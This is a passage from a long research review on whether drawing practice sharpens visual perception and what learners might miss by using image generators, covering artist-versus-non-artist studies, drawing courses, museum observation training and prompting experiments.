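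The two results may not conflict. The perspective grid in Paris inflated people's settings by only about 7%, so the artists had much less error to avoid. If practice reduces the error by a quarter, as it seemed to in New York, the Paris artists would have been less than two percentage points better, and a study of 37 people could easily miss a difference that small.

Perdreau and Cavanagh also tested lightness, by asking people to match a grey patch that lay in a shadow. The artists seemed slightly less affected by the shadow, but the difference could have been chance, and they were still far from seeing the patch as it really was. In the size task, the students and professionals took 15 or 16 seconds over each setting, while the non-artists took under nine. Someone with an innocent eye should find the task quick and easy, so the artists were probably trying to correct for what they saw,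 without much success.

In their third test, people searched for a square with a notch cut out of it among complete squares. When a circle sat in the notch, people tended to see a complete square partly hidden behind the circle, which made the notched square hard to find. Anyone who could see the shapes exactly as drawn would have found it immediately, but the artists slowed down as much as everyone else.

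The evidence on shape constancy is also mixed. Thouless reported in 1932 that trained artists made smaller errors than other people, and Cohen and Jones found that people who resisted shape constancy drew more accurately. Two later attempts to replicate Cohen and Jones's result failed. Ostrofsky and colleagues had people match pictures of a door seen at various angles, and the artists were no more accurate than the non-artists. They mention several possible reasons for the disagreement. For example, the shading on the floor and ceiling of their computer-drawn room gave conflicting cues about depth, which may have weakened the effect.

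Studies of visual illusions more consistently find no clear advantage for people who draw. Chamberlain and colleagues tested three illusions, including the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks. The art students made slightly smaller errors on all three, but each difference could easily be due to chance. Chamberlain and Wagemans had already found no artist advantage on a range of illusions in 2015.

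Art students were about as susceptible to illusions as the comparison groups, even though most of the art students had drawn several times a week for years. They should have done better if art schools attract people with sharp eyes, or if drawing sharpens their eyes further. A learner who never draws is therefore unlikely to miss out on much resistance to illusions. The studies can't rule out a small loss, though, because with about 40 people in each group, a difference of less than about 0.6 standard deviations will often go undetected.

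### Hidden figures, rotated blocks and blurred pictures

In the hidden figures test, people see a simple outline above a complicated pattern and have 12 seconds to decide whether the pattern contains the outline. The task resembles part of drawing, since someone drawing a bicycle has to pick out the triangle of the frame from everything around it. Artists did better in studies by Kozbelt, by Chamberlain and colleagues, and by Drake and colleagues, and in another study from 2002.

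Two other studies had different results. Drake and colleagues report that one from 2013 found no difference between art students and others, and that in one from 2015 the students who were not studying art did better. In both, however, people who drew more accurately found more of the figures. This could suggest that drawing skill matters more than being an art student, but the two Brooklyn studies don't support that. Chamberlain and colleagues found no reliable link between any perception test and drawing after accounting for group. Drake and colleagues looked within each group and found only one link, between art students' drawings of a face and a test of spotting circles among scattered lines.

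If drawing practice sharpened these abilities, the better drawers in each group should usually have had more of them. No such correlation appeared, which is weak evidence against the idea. In a group of 40, a correlation weaker than about 0.3 is hard to distinguish from chance. Students who all passed the same admissions test also differ less from one another than people in general do, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

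*Artists' Drawing Strategies Serve to Overcome Visual Processing Limitations* suggests a different explanation for the hidden figures results, which is that artists may simply be better at choosing where to look. Someone who looks at the right part of the pattern first will find the shape sooner.

In mental rotation tests, people decide whether two drawings of objects built from blocks show the same object from different angles. The art students in the earlier Brooklyn study did better, but the difference was no longer reliable once Chamberlain and colleagues allowed for non-verbal reasoning. In the later study, the difference remained reliable after the same correction. The correction may also remove part of the benefit the researchers were looking for, because the reasoning test involves completing visual patterns, and years of drawing may have improved people's visual reasoning.

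Whether people who draw are better at naming blurred pictures may depend on the pictures used. Kozbelt's artists were better at it, and so were the art students tested by Drake and colleagues, who used the same pictures. The art students tested by Chamberlain and colleagues were not, but they saw a new set of mostly straightforward photographs. Chamberlain and colleagues point out that some of Kozbelt's pictures had unusual cropping or viewpoints. People who draw may be more used to odd viewpoints, which would be a real advantage but a much narrower one than being good at making sense of blurred images.

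The largest perceptual gap in the earlier Brooklyn study (16% of the variation) came from a display of moving dots that looks like a cylinder turning either left or right. The direction seems to flip, and it flipped more often for the art students. Chamberlain and colleagues interpret this as evidence that art students have better control over their attention. But the art students also reported more flips when asked to hold one direction for as long as possible, which is hard to reconcile with better control.

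### Visual memory

Drawing practice might also give people better memory. Perdreau and Cavanagh think artists' accuracy comes from better memory for how an object is put together. In a 2015 paper, they reported that drawing experts have better visual memory while drawing. A 1992 study also found better visual memory in artists.

*Can Art Change the Way We See?*, a review by Benear, Sunday and colleagues of research on artists' perception, describes weaker results. In a 2011 study, artists rated their own visual imagination more highly than non-artists did and put more details into their drawings, but afterwards they remembered no more of the objects and scenes. Another study found that fifth-year art students were better than first-years at drawing a work of art from memory after studying it. Its researchers concluded that training improves mental imagery, but Benear and colleagues point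 out that students with poor imagery may have dropped out before the fifth year.

These tests also involve different kinds of memory. Someone drawing a mug benefits from remembering the tilt of its handle for a second, not from remembering later that there was a mug. A learner who uses an image generator could be excellent at remembering which objects they saw but have no practice at briefly holding a visual detail in mind.

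### Choosing lines and where to start

Outside freehand drawing, people who draw have the most consistent advantage over people who do not in choosing which lines to draw. Ostrofsky and colleagues asked people to trace a photograph of an elephant with 30 short strips of tape. The task required no pencil skill and the photograph supplied the proportions, but there wasn't enough tape to trace everything, so people had to choose which details to leave out.

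Three judges experienced at drawing rated the artists' elephants as more accurate. The artists also used more T-junctions, averaging 1.25 per elephant compared with 0.40 for the non-artists. A T-junction is a place where one edge stops at another because it passes behind it, as the line of the back does at an ear, and it shows which part is in front. Kozbelt and others had found a similar advantage for artists with a photograph of a face, and Chamberlain and colleagues found one of 0.63 standard deviations with an elephant and 40 strips.

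In *Where to draw the line?*, people rated line drawings of real scenes as more representative of the scene when experienced artists had made them. The contours that people drew most consistently were more often the edges of objects, and people tended to draw them first. Pictures made of only those contours were easier to recognise than pictures made of the least consistent ones.

Even so, choosing lines is only part of drawing. Ostrofsky and colleagues also had everyone draw an octopus freehand from a photograph. People who did well with the tape drew better octopuses, as did people who made smaller errors with the spheres. Performance on those two tasks together accounted for only about 20% of the differences in the drawings.

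Art students may also start their drawings with different parts. Drake and colleagues had people copy a complicated geometric figure made of 18 parts and recorded which six they drew first. The art students were more likely to begin with the large structure, such as the main rectangle, a difference of 0.94 standard deviations. People who began that way also drew the still life and the face more accurately. But the art students' finished copies of the figure were not reliably better than the other participants' copies, scoring 22.7 points out of 36 against 21.1. On a second copying task, with simpler drawings, the groups did not differ in where they started.

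Drawing teachers often tell students to start with the overall proportions, so this habit may come from instruction. If so, non-artists lack it more because they haven't been taught it than because their eye is untrained. Someone who only types prompts has no use for this advice because they never choose which line to draw first.

### Looking at pictures without making them

None of these comparisons separates the effect of making pictures from the effect of looking at them. Art students do a great deal of both, and the psychology students presumably do less of both. Someone who spends hours a day choosing among generated pictures looks a lot but doesn't draw, so whether they miss out on skills depends on which activity develops them.

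Benear and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which artists and "sophisticated" viewers, such as gallery owners, moved their eyes in wider sweeps across paintings than inexperienced viewers did. Gallery owners don't necessarily draw, so the habit may come from looking at art. Other studies have found that artists spend less time than other people looking at the figures in a painting and more time on the background and composition. But Benear and colleagues found no study that linked such patterns to better performance on a specific test of perception, so the gallery owners may have been no better than inexperienced viewers at judging an angle, for example.

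Chow, Palmeri and Gauthier (2022) surveyed 142 people about their experience of visual art, which ranged from little to fairly high, and tested how well they recognised many kinds of objects, according to a summary in Physician's Weekly. The data were about nine and a half times as likely if art experience and object recognition were unrelated as if they were related. This makes it unlikely that art experience broadly improves object recognition. The result is little evidence about judging proportions, because someone can recognise objects well and still judge their proportions badly.

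Benear and colleagues looked for research that systematically compared drawing with photography, painting, sculpture or the study of art history, and found none. Photographers would make a particularly good comparison because they choose viewpoints, frame pictures and reject most of what they take, much as people do with image generators, but don't have to draw the angles they see.

### What art students could do before the course began

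Chamberlain and colleagues tested their art students within two weeks of the start of the course, before the college could teach them much. The students were already far better than the comparison group at drawing, and better at finding hidden figures. This is a selection effect, and a deliberate one at Pratt, which admits students based on their artistic and drawing skills.

The groups differed in other ways too. The art students scored 7.0 out of 12 on the reasoning test, against 5.1 for the psychology students, and Drake and colleagues found almost the same gap. In both studies the art students were paid $40, while the others received course credit. Drake and colleagues acknowledge that the art students may have tried harder as a result. The payment might have made them a little more patient with the hidden figures, though it couldn't have taught them to draw.

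Most of the art students had been drawing every day or several times a week for at least two years, so their advantages were not necessarily innate. This earlier practice may have caused the gap, although the degree had not. It is equally possible that people who easily pick shapes out of a pattern find drawing rewarding as young children and keep doing it.

Research on children has not settled whether drawing practice builds perceptual skill. Drake and colleagues cite a study in which children who drew more realistically were also better at finding hidden figures, even after the researchers allowed for age, IQ and years of art lessons. Work with artistically gifted children suggests that this ability can appear before any formal training, but children who have had no lessons may still have practised a lot on their own.

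If drawing practice made people better at finding hidden figures, a learner who uses an image generator instead will probably miss that benefit. But if people who draw were already better at it before they started, using a generator won't change the learner's ability. Testing people only once can't show which explanation is right, so Chamberlain and colleagues planned to test their art students again after five months of drawing classes.

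Even with a second test, it is hard to separate the effect of teaching from the effect of being the kind of person who goes to art school. Benear and colleagues conclude that the field needs controlled training studies, ideally ones that randomly assign people to art training or some other training and then test their vision in several ways. They add that many artists begin lessons young, which makes it hard to test them before they have practiced. Adult beginners would be easier to recruit.

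## What changes when people are taught to draw

In *Learning to See by Learning to Draw* (2021), Chamberlain and colleagues followed the same 42 first-year art students at the Pratt Institute through a foundation course with eight hours of drawing instruction a week, plus homework. The students took the tests within two weeks of starting, about two months later, and about three months after that.

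Researchers who follow students over time can compare each one with their own starting point instead of with someone who never wanted to go to art school. If a skill doesn't change after months of lessons, learners who skip drawing miss out on less.

### Five months of lessons at Pratt

In every session, the students drew a ten-minute still life like the first one. The judges were ten students from another college and six of Pratt's drawing tutors, who didn't know who made each drawing. The table shows the average scores for the still life and for most of the other tests. "None" in the last column means any change could easily be due to chance.

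| Test | Start | Two months | Five months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still life (out of 7) | 3.48 | 3.51 | 3.82 | better |
| Choosing lines for an elephant (out of 7) | 2.71 | 2.70 | 2.85 | none |
| Creativity (out of 19) | 13.2 | 15.0 | 13.1 | none |
| Mental rotation, seconds per answer | 9.6 | 7.4 | 5.4 | faster |
| Mental rotation, correct answers | 82% | 79% | 75% | worse |
| Hidden figures, seconds per answer | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 | faster |
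| Hidden figures, correct answers | 78% | 84% | 73% | none |
| Turning cylinder, reversals per minute | 17.6 | 19.9 | 22.7 | more |
| Blurred pictures named (out of 15) | 5.4 | 6.2 | 6.1 | none |
| Müller-Lyer illusion, error in pixels | 32.8 | 32.1 | 32.6 | none |

The students' still lifes improved by about a third of a point, or a little under half a standard deviation, which is a modest gain for five months of instruction. These students had started about 1.5 points ahead of the psychology students in the earlier comparison, so the improvement was less than a quarter of their initial lead.

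The Pratt students who drew worst at the start gained slightly more, which might mean that beginners improve faster. But the tendency was weak, and low scorers tend to do better the second time anyway because some of them were having a bad day the first time.

All of the improvement came in the second half of the course. In the first two months, the students learned two-point perspective and how to draw invented forms in space, and their still lifes hardly changed. Then they learned to show light and dark, to combine tone with outlines and to convey movement, and their scores rose. The judges' criteria included whether the lines conveyed depth, and students who had time could add shading, so part of the gain may have come from better shading rather than more accurate proportions. Perspective may also take a few months to become useful in a ten-minute drawing. The judges gave each drawing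 only one overall score, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the judges taught the course and may have favored the style they taught, but their ratings agreed closely with those of the untrained judges (a correlation of 0.81). Familiarity with the test probably doesn't explain the gain either, because it should have helped most between the first and second sessions, when scores barely changed.

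### Faster answers on the spatial tests

The gains in mental rotation look much larger than the gain in drawing. By the end, the students took 44% less time per answer, but their accuracy fell from 82% to 75%, which suggests that some of the extra speed was haste. That fall is not trivial, because guessing every answer would give a score of about 50%.

Repeating the tests could have made the students faster even without drawing lessons. Chamberlain and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found this effect in tests of mental rotation and hidden figures, and that the lack of a control group is a significant limitation of their study. But they note that they used different images in each session and gave everyone practice trials first. The students also improved on only some of the tests, mostly those where they had already beaten the psychology students, as one would expect if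 those tests measure skills practised in drawing.

The pattern of gains is less convincing than the other two arguments, because repetition also helps more with some tests than others. People can get faster at rotating blocks by finding a shortcut, such as checking only one corner. There is no obvious shortcut for an illusion, and the researchers didn't tell anyone how large their error was. Also testing the psychology students three times would have shown how much of the gain in speed came from repetition.

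The researchers asked students to make the turning cylinder appear to change direction as often as they could. By the end, the students managed about five more flips a minute than at the start. The gain could reflect better control of attention or a knack for this particular display.

Chamberlain and colleagues found no link between how much students' drawing improved and how much they gained on the spatial tests. A link would be expected if drawing practice had improved the spatial skills. The correlations between gains in drawing and changes in rotation speed, hidden-figure speed and cylinder flips were all between −0.11 and 0.19. The researchers suggest that other parts of the foundation course, such as three-dimensional design, may have improved mental rotation.

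This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the students' estimated rates of improvement in drawing barely differed from one another. They gained an average of 0.17 points per session, with an estimated spread between students of only 0.009 points. A correlation with gains on the spatial tests would therefore have been very hard to detect, even if drawing had caused all of those gains.

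More surprisingly, five months of lessons made no reliable difference to the average score for choosing lines. Apart from freehand drawing, this is the skill in which people who draw have the most consistent advantage over people who don't. The students may have learned it earlier, or people who are good at it may be more likely to go to art school. Students whose still lifes improved more also tended to improve more at choosing lines (a correlation of 0.50), which is one sign that the skill develops along with drawing.

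### Drawing students and chemistry students

In *The artist emerges*, Schlegel, Alexander and colleagues (2015) followed 17 Dartmouth College undergraduates taking an introductory drawing or painting course and a comparison group of 18 taking organic chemistry. The art courses lasted 11 weeks, with four hours of classes and about 15 to 20 hours of outside work each week, or roughly 210 to 260 hours in total.

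Once a month, the students lay in a brain scanner and made ten 30-second pencil drawings of people in photographs. Art teachers call these gesture drawings, which are meant to capture a pose in a few flowing lines. Two raters who didn't know which group a student belonged to scored each drawing from 1 to 10 for the quality of its lines, its resemblance to the figure and its expressiveness.

The art and chemistry students did not differ reliably in the first month. Over the following months, the art students improved more, and a difference that large would rarely occur by chance (*p* = 0.003). The *p*-value doesn't measure how much better their drawings became, and Schlegel and colleagues report no standardised effect size.

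In the scanner, the students had a drawing pad on their stomachs and had to keep their heads still, so they could hardly see what they were drawing. They must therefore have become better at picking out the important lines of a pose or at turning what they saw into hand movements, rather than at noticing and correcting mistakes on the paper. The second possibility fits Tchalenko and Miall's suggestion that people can work out the hand movements for a shape while still looking at it.

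The brain scans also suggest that learning to draw involves changes in how the brain controls the hand. Schlegel and colleagues trained a computer program to tell art students from chemistry students by their brain activity while drawing. It couldn't do so reliably in the first month, but by the last month it was right 82.9% of the time. The largest cluster of activity it used was in a part of the cerebellum connected to the areas that control the hand and arm. The study was small, with 35 people, and the program's success doesn't show what the art students' brains were doing differently. Still, we would expect this result if the courses had strengthened a link between seeing and moving.

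Someone who types prompts gets no practice at turning a pose into lines without looking at the paper. Of all the skills in these studies, this is perhaps the one people are least likely to learn from using an image generator.

The students chose their own courses, however, and people who sign up for drawing may improve faster than people who sign up for chemistry, even with the same practice. The art students had more reason to care about the drawings they made in the scanner. Some were not complete beginners, because the painting course required the drawing course first. The raters also scored expressiveness, so a livelier drawing could have earned a higher mark without being more accurate.

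Schlegel and colleagues also tested the students on two illusions, the Müller-Lyer illusion and one in which a uniformly grey rectangle looks darker on one side. The students made 100 judgements about each illusion every month. Compared with the chemistry students, the art students did not become less susceptible to the illusions or more consistent in their judgements, and their brain activity during the tests changed no differently.

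This agrees with the results from Pratt and with most comparisons of artists and non-artists.

The findings on creativity conflict. The Dartmouth art students' scores rose compared with the chemistry students', while the Pratt students' scores did not rise. Chamberlain and colleagues suggest that the Pratt students may have been too experienced for the test to detect further progress. The later difference between the two Dartmouth groups is hard to interpret because their creativity scores already differed clearly in the first session. Within the art group, gains in creativity were almost unrelated to gains in drawing (a correlation of 0.06).

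### A year of portraits

Portrait training seems to do little to improve face recognition. Chamberlain and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Tree and others that tested 64 art students on face recognition at the beginning and end of a year-long foundation course that included a lot of portraiture. The students did not improve significantly compared with a control group.

This need not contradict the experiment by Fan, Yamins and Turk-Browne, who tested people on the objects they had practised drawing, whereas a general face test uses the faces of strangers. Adults have also spent their whole lives telling faces apart, so a year of drawing portraits adds little to their experience. A portrait student may have learned a lot about how wide a nose is relative to the eyes and still be no better at remembering who someone is.

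Learners who generate portraits instead of drawing them would therefore probably miss out on skill in drawing faces, and perhaps in measuring them. There is no sign that they would be worse than portrait students at recognising people.

### Drawing lessons with random assignment

Neither Pratt nor Dartmouth randomly assigned students to courses. Two recent trials of drawing lessons did randomly assign people, but they didn't compare how well the taught and untaught groups could draw at the end.

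Marina Martinčević and Andrea Vranić (2023) randomly assigned 73 university students with no formal art training to drawing, origami or colouring, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Color me happy*. The drawing and origami groups trained for about three hours over three weeks, and colouring was the control activity. The researchers tested several spatial skills before the training, straight afterwards and six months later, and found that the training had no significant effect on any of them.

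The drawing group got moderately better at mental rotation and at remembering a sequence of positions. But the colouring group also got moderately better at one of the tests, and still showed gains six months later. Some of this is probably the effect of taking the same kind of test twice. If the Pratt study had included a control group, those students might have seemed to benefit too. However, three hours is very little practice, and only 37 students came back for the last test. The trial makes it unlikely that a short drawing course has a large effect on spatial ability, but it provides little evidence about the effect of drawing for years.

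Uno, Browne and colleagues (2025) tested a much longer course in *Effects of a digital visual art learning intervention in healthy older adults*. Their participants, in Sendai, Japan, were aged 65 to 74 and had not painted since their school art classes. Of the 72 who finished the trial, 37 took 20 weekly 90-minute lessons in drawing on a screen with a digital pen. The other 35 carried on as usual and avoided art. The lessons covered line, light and shade, colour, composition and perspective. People drew everything themselves, although some exercises involved tracing photographs.

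The taught group worked from photographs to draw a block and a hand holding a pencil, once in the first lesson and again in the last. A fine arts professor scored the drawings for line, proportion, accuracy and perspective. The average score rose from 6.1 to 8.2 out of 24.

Individual improvement varied widely around that average. Uno and colleagues split the group by how much each person had improved. The 19 who improved most went from 6.1 to 10.2, while the other 18 went from 6.1 to 6.2. So about half of these beginners improved very little, even after 30 hours of lessons. Without a course like this, they would have drawn almost as well, although they might have missed out on the pleasure of it.

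Even the gain among the others is hard to attribute to learning to draw. Everyone was new to the digital pen at the first test and had used it for months by the last, so some of the gain may have come from getting better with the pen. The control group could have helped to show how much people improve when they take the test a second time, but Uno and colleagues gave the drawing test only to the people who took lessons. We therefore can't use the random assignment to estimate the trial's effect on drawing.

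Both groups took tests of thinking, memory and mood, and none of these showed a significant benefit from the lessons. The closest was a short test of planning and self-control (*p* = 0.06), but with 18 measures, one result near that level would be unsurprising by chance alone. People whose drawing improved more did not gain more on these tests either, and on one memory test they gained less.

Random assignment to drawing practice is practical. *Spatial Visualization of Human Anatomy through Art Using Technical Drawing Exercises* (2022) randomly assigned 84 first-year medical students, 43 of them to art training meant to help them with anatomy.

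### Learning to observe without drawing

Drawing courses also involve a lot of looking. If the looking produces most of the benefit, learners could get much of it without drawing. Medical and nursing schools have tested something close to this by taking students to art museums, where they look at paintings for a long time and describe what they see. The schools hope the students will later notice more about their patients.

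In *Cultural adaptation, the 3-month efficacy of visual art training*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 106 nursing students in Changsha, China, to four hours of this training or none. All the students also took the usual course in assessing patients.

Groups of five or six spent three of the four hours in a museum with a guide, looking at Chinese oil paintings. They had five minutes to observe each painting, ten to interpret it, five to reflect and ten to discuss it. The guides kept asking what else the groups could find. In the fourth hour, a nursing professor led them in the same way through four clinical photographs, including one of a diabetic foot. The training, as described, didn't involve drawing.

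Three months later, the students had 40 minutes to write down everything they observed in four new clinical photographs, along with their diagnoses. Two graders who didn't know which students had been to the museum compared the answers with a list that five nursing professors had agreed on.

| | Before | Three months later | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations, trained group | 17.4% | 27.2% | +9.8 |
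| Observations, control group | 16.2% | 15.5% | −0.7 |
| Diagnoses, trained group | 23.1% | 26.1% | +2.9 |
| Diagnoses, control group | 22.0% | 22.4% | +0.4 |

The trained students listed many more of the details that the professors had noticed. This is a large effect for four hours of teaching, and it lasted for three months. The second test used different photographs, but they can't explain the result, because both groups saw them and the control group did slightly worse.

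In diagnosis, the trained group gained about 2.5 points more than the control group, but the figures are compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about −2 to +7. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

So people can get better at reporting what is in a picture without drawing anything. But the fourth hour of training was very similar to the test, and it may have helped more than the three hours with the paintings. The training may also have taught students to write down things they had already noticed but thought too obvious to mention. A student who now writes "the patient is sitting up in bed" gets credit if it's on the list, even if they would have noticed it before the training.

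These limits are common in studies of similar training. *The Use of Art Observation Interventions to Improve Medical Students' Diagnostic Skills* (Mehta and Agius, 2023) reviewed 15 studies. In 14 of them, students made more observations after the training, but only four studies used random assignment. Only one checked whether the extra observations were clinically relevant. In that study, trained students reported more clinical details than the control group, but the percentage of their findings that helped with diagnosis was no higher.

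Matsumoto's (2026) review, *Effects of visual art observation on technical skills in novice healthcare learners*, is more critical. It excluded any training that involved drawing, so it helps show what looking can do alone. Matsumoto accepts that learners list more details after the training, but finds no sound evidence that they diagnose patients more accurately. Many of the studies used different pictures before and after the training without showing that the two sets were equally difficult. Most training also included group discussion, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from looking at the pictures and how much from hearing what others saw in them.

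Matsumoto also found no studies that compared museum training with other ways of teaching the same skills. A comparison with drawing lessons would be especially useful. Half of the nursing students could sketch the paintings for four hours while the other half discussed them.

### Sketching and looking in biology classes

Naturalists have long sketched specimens to study them. *Strategies to Build Observation Skills for Integrative and Organismal Biology Undergraduates* (Goss, Goedde-Matthews and Furrow, 2026) reviews 53 studies on teaching people to observe, from preschool to medical school. It separates studies in which learners interpreted art from those in which they made it.

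Twenty-four studies were about interpreting art, all with students of college age or older and none in biology. In 21 of them, the students made more or better observations, or felt more confident about observing. Many of these studies also appear in the two medical reviews, so the three reviews are not independent evidence. Only six studies involved making art, and three of those had learners write poems, model clay animals or build objects from construction toys.

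The remaining three studies included sketching. In one, people who kept illustrated nature journals felt more confident about observing and more connected to nature, which doesn't show that they observed better. In the other two, learners sketched alongside so many other activities that Goss and colleagues could not tell what the sketching contributed. In one of these, students kept journals about the moon, and those who made more entries, with higher quality and more variety, did better on later tests of knowledge and spatial reasoning. But hard-working students probably keep fuller journals and do better on tests anyway.

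None of the six studies had a control group. Goss and colleagues think that making art encourages students to slow down and look more closely. This is plausible, since people who try to draw a leaf often notice details they had overlooked. But without a group that looked at the same things for just as long without drawing, we can't tell whether drawing itself helped or only made people look for longer.

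Far more evidence supports interpreting art than sketching as a way to teach observation, mainly because researchers have studied interpretation more. This gap does not show that sketching works less well.

Looking at art doesn't always improve other kinds of observation, either. Goss and colleagues describe a study in which veterinary students became better at observing paintings but not at observing cells under a microscope. Teaching people where to look may be more effective. In another study in their review, medical learners became better at noticing the relevant features after watching videos that marked what an expert was looking at and blurred everything else. This fits the theory that skilled drawers have mostly learned where to look, and suggests that people can learn some of that without drawing.

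### Guided looking and prompting

A learner with an image generator also spends a lot of time looking at pictures, but can choose among four of them in a few seconds and has little reason to study the three they reject. The nursing students spent half an hour on a single painting, with a guide who kept asking them for more observations. A teacher could ask students to spend just as long on one generated picture and list everything in it, including anything that looks wrong. Based on the evidence from Changsha, they might well become better at noticing details.

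Students trained to observe pictures in museums might not become better at judging proportions. A nurse can write "swollen left foot" without judging how much wider it is than the right one, but someone drawing the feet has to choose a width for each. The museum studies mostly scored what students wrote or said about pictures, so they can't show whether the training would have improved a drawing. The training might help a little with features that people can put into words, such as where the eyes sit in a face.

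## Trials with image generators

In many studies, people make pictures with an image generator, but the research usually stops once the pictures are finished. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no long trial that includes an unaided drawing test. The existing studies can show how much artistic training helps people who use the tool, and how much viewers can tell about a person from a finished picture.

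### Two weeks of landscape sketching

The trial closest to this question is by Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward sustainable aesthetic education*. They randomly assigned 63 art and design students at Jimei University in China to one of two versions of a two-week landscape sketching workshop. Both versions required students to draw scenery from observation. The 31 students in the AI group could use image generators and chatbots to find ideas, try out compositions and revise their work. The other 32 could use search engines, design software and ordinary digital drawing tools, but no AI.

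The researchers measured critical thinking disposition, which is how inclined someone is to think critically. The AI group improved more, by 0.70 standard deviations. This result is weak evidence about drawing, because a student could become more inclined to weigh alternatives without getting better at judging the slope of a roof.

Liu and colleagues also collected the landscapes, but scoring them for accuracy would have shown little about drawing skill, because the AI group could use AI to make theirs. If everyone had drawn one more landscape without AI, the workshop would have been a short version of the missing trial, though perhaps too short. The Pratt students' still lifes hardly changed in their first two months of drawing lessons, so a difference between two groups of about 30 after two weeks would be easy to miss.

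In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested people without the generator after they had used it, but not on drawing. Their 36 participants, mostly from a university community in the United States, designed social media adverts in two sessions, one with a generator and one without. Half had the generator first. After each session, they listed unusual uses for everyday objects, as a test of creative thinking, and solved anagrams.

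One 25-minute session with the generator made no overall difference to these scores. People new to generative AI improved more on the creative thinking test than people who had used it before, but the subgroups were small.

*The Cultivation of Innovative Modeling Design Ability* describes a longer comparison of two groups of art students. One group used AI tools for a 16-week term, and both took tests before and after. It is unclear from the paper's outline of the design whether the AI group used the tools on the final test.

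### Copying a picture with a 30-word prompt

If drawing teaches people to analyse what they see, people who draw should be better at describing a picture to a generator. Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, tested this with 50 professional artists, who had been active in visual art for an average of 22 years, and 49 laypeople. The researchers matched the groups on education and on whether English was their first language.

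In the copying task, people looked at a picture and had two minutes to write a prompt of up to 30 words to reproduce it as closely as possible. The generator returned four images, and they had 30 seconds to pick the best. They did this with four pictures. In the second task, they tried to produce images as different as possible from four other pictures. To make this harder, the researchers fixed the opening words of each prompt, so a person might have to begin the prompt with a grey Mini Cooper and still make the image as different from the original photograph as they could.

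The researchers scored the images with CLIP, a model that turns a picture into a list of hundreds of numbers. Pictures with similar content or style get similar lists. If we treat the lists for two pictures as arrows, *a* and *b*, their cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles. For example, if each list had only two numbers, pictures at (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

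The artists' copies scored 0.03 higher than the laypeople's. The artists' divergent images scored 0.02 lower, meaning they were further from the originals. Differences this large would rarely occur by chance (*p* < 0.001 for copying and *p* = 0.03 for diverging), and they remained after the researchers allowed for the artists' greater experience with AI.

Scores varied so little within each group that these small differences gave the artists a lead of roughly 0.8 standard deviations in copying and 0.4 in diverging. That is much less than the lead first-year art students had over psychology students when both groups drew with a pencil, even though these artists had decades more experience than those students. The measures are too different for an exact comparison, but the generator seems to have removed a good part of the artists' advantage.

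The two groups did equally well at choosing among the four images. This could have been the most relevant result, because people who use generators spend much of their time choosing. But the four images were usually very similar, with an average similarity of 0.93 in the copying task and 0.91 in the other, so people skilled at judging images had little chance to do better than the rest.

Eisenmann and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can interpret pictures. Its prompts produced copies about as close as the artists' copies. Its divergent images were on average 0.05 further from the originals than the artists' were, although the best individual images came from people. GPT-4o had no experience of drawing from observation, so by this measure a good description is enough to copy a picture without that experience.

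The measure also differs from drawing accuracy. CLIP is sensitive to what a picture shows and to its style, so a generated mug with its handle at the wrong angle could still score close to 1. Someone could do well in the copying task by recognising and naming a 1980s cartoon style, without judging proportions.

The artists' prompts were more likely to specify a style, which suggests that they knew more about art and had more words for it. People can learn both of these from books and galleries. The artists may also have been more motivated, since 22% of them waived the €3.75 payment. Nobody drew anything in the experiment, so it couldn't show whether people who drew better also wrote better prompts.

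The generator was Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, a 2023 model that the researchers chose partly for its speed. Participants could not revise their prompts or give it the original picture. Many current generators accept a picture as input, which would make the copying task almost pointless.

The experiment suggests that a learner who skips an artistic education might be slightly worse at prompting. It doesn't show whether prompting can replace any of that education, because the artists had learned their skills before they used the generator.

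### Meeting a brief and arranging a scene

Visual training may help more when the picture has to serve a purpose. Juul's *Do Visual Designers Generate Better AI Pictures?* describes a 2025 study in which students from a technical university and a design school used a generator to make a "brutalist medieval castle". Experts from the company Mood Visuals rated the two groups' castles as equally attractive, but judged that the design students' castles fitted the brief much better. The design students also used a larger vocabulary and tried more varied prompts.

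A technical student could therefore make a beautiful castle that did not fit the client's brief. But design schools teach students to interpret briefs as well as to draw, and the study did not include a drawing test. The design students' advantage may have come from thinking harder about what "brutalist" means.

Drawing skill matters more directly when the generator takes a sketch as input. *SketchFlex (2025)* presents a tool in which people draw rough outlines to show where each object should go. Of its 12 test users, those with painting experience were better at placing and sizing objects. Four of them drew detailed outlines, and their pictures overlapped slightly more with the target picture. However, some of the experienced users were frustrated that the tool did not always follow their careful lines. For example, it turned one person's hovering dragon into a large standing one.

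This is weak evidence at most, because only 12 people took part and they didn't draw without the tool afterwards. But it fits the idea that judging size and position remains useful as long as the person, not the generator, decides where things go. In *Is High Sketching Proficiency Still an Advantage?*, Islas Munoz, Lozano Robledo and Novoa Munoz raise the same issue for vehicle designers.

### What a mark for an assisted picture measures

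Classroom studies last longer than these experiments, but they tend to grade work that students made with the generator. In *Assessment Equity of Creativity in AI-Assisted Art Production*, Alghamdi followed 40 women on a 13-week colour course at Umm Al-Qura University in Saudi Arabia. Twenty designed and painted a picture entirely by hand. The other 20 wrote prompts for a generator, printed the result as a black outline and painted it in acrylics on canvas. Art education specialists marked all the paintings without knowing which method each student had used.

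| Criterion | By hand | AI-assisted | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovative idea | 4.80 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Lines and composition | 4.90 | 5.15 | 6 |
| Colour expression | 5.95 | 6.60 | 8 |
| Visual processing | 7.50 | 7.80 | 10 |

The AI group scored higher on every criterion, but most of the differences could easily be due to chance. Alghamdi reports the difference in innovative ideas as statistically significant, with *p* = 0.050. That figure is correct only for a test that looks for a difference in one direction, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.10. A separate comparison of grades is more convincing. Twelve of the AI group received the top grade for their idea, compared with only four of the others (*p* = 0.012).

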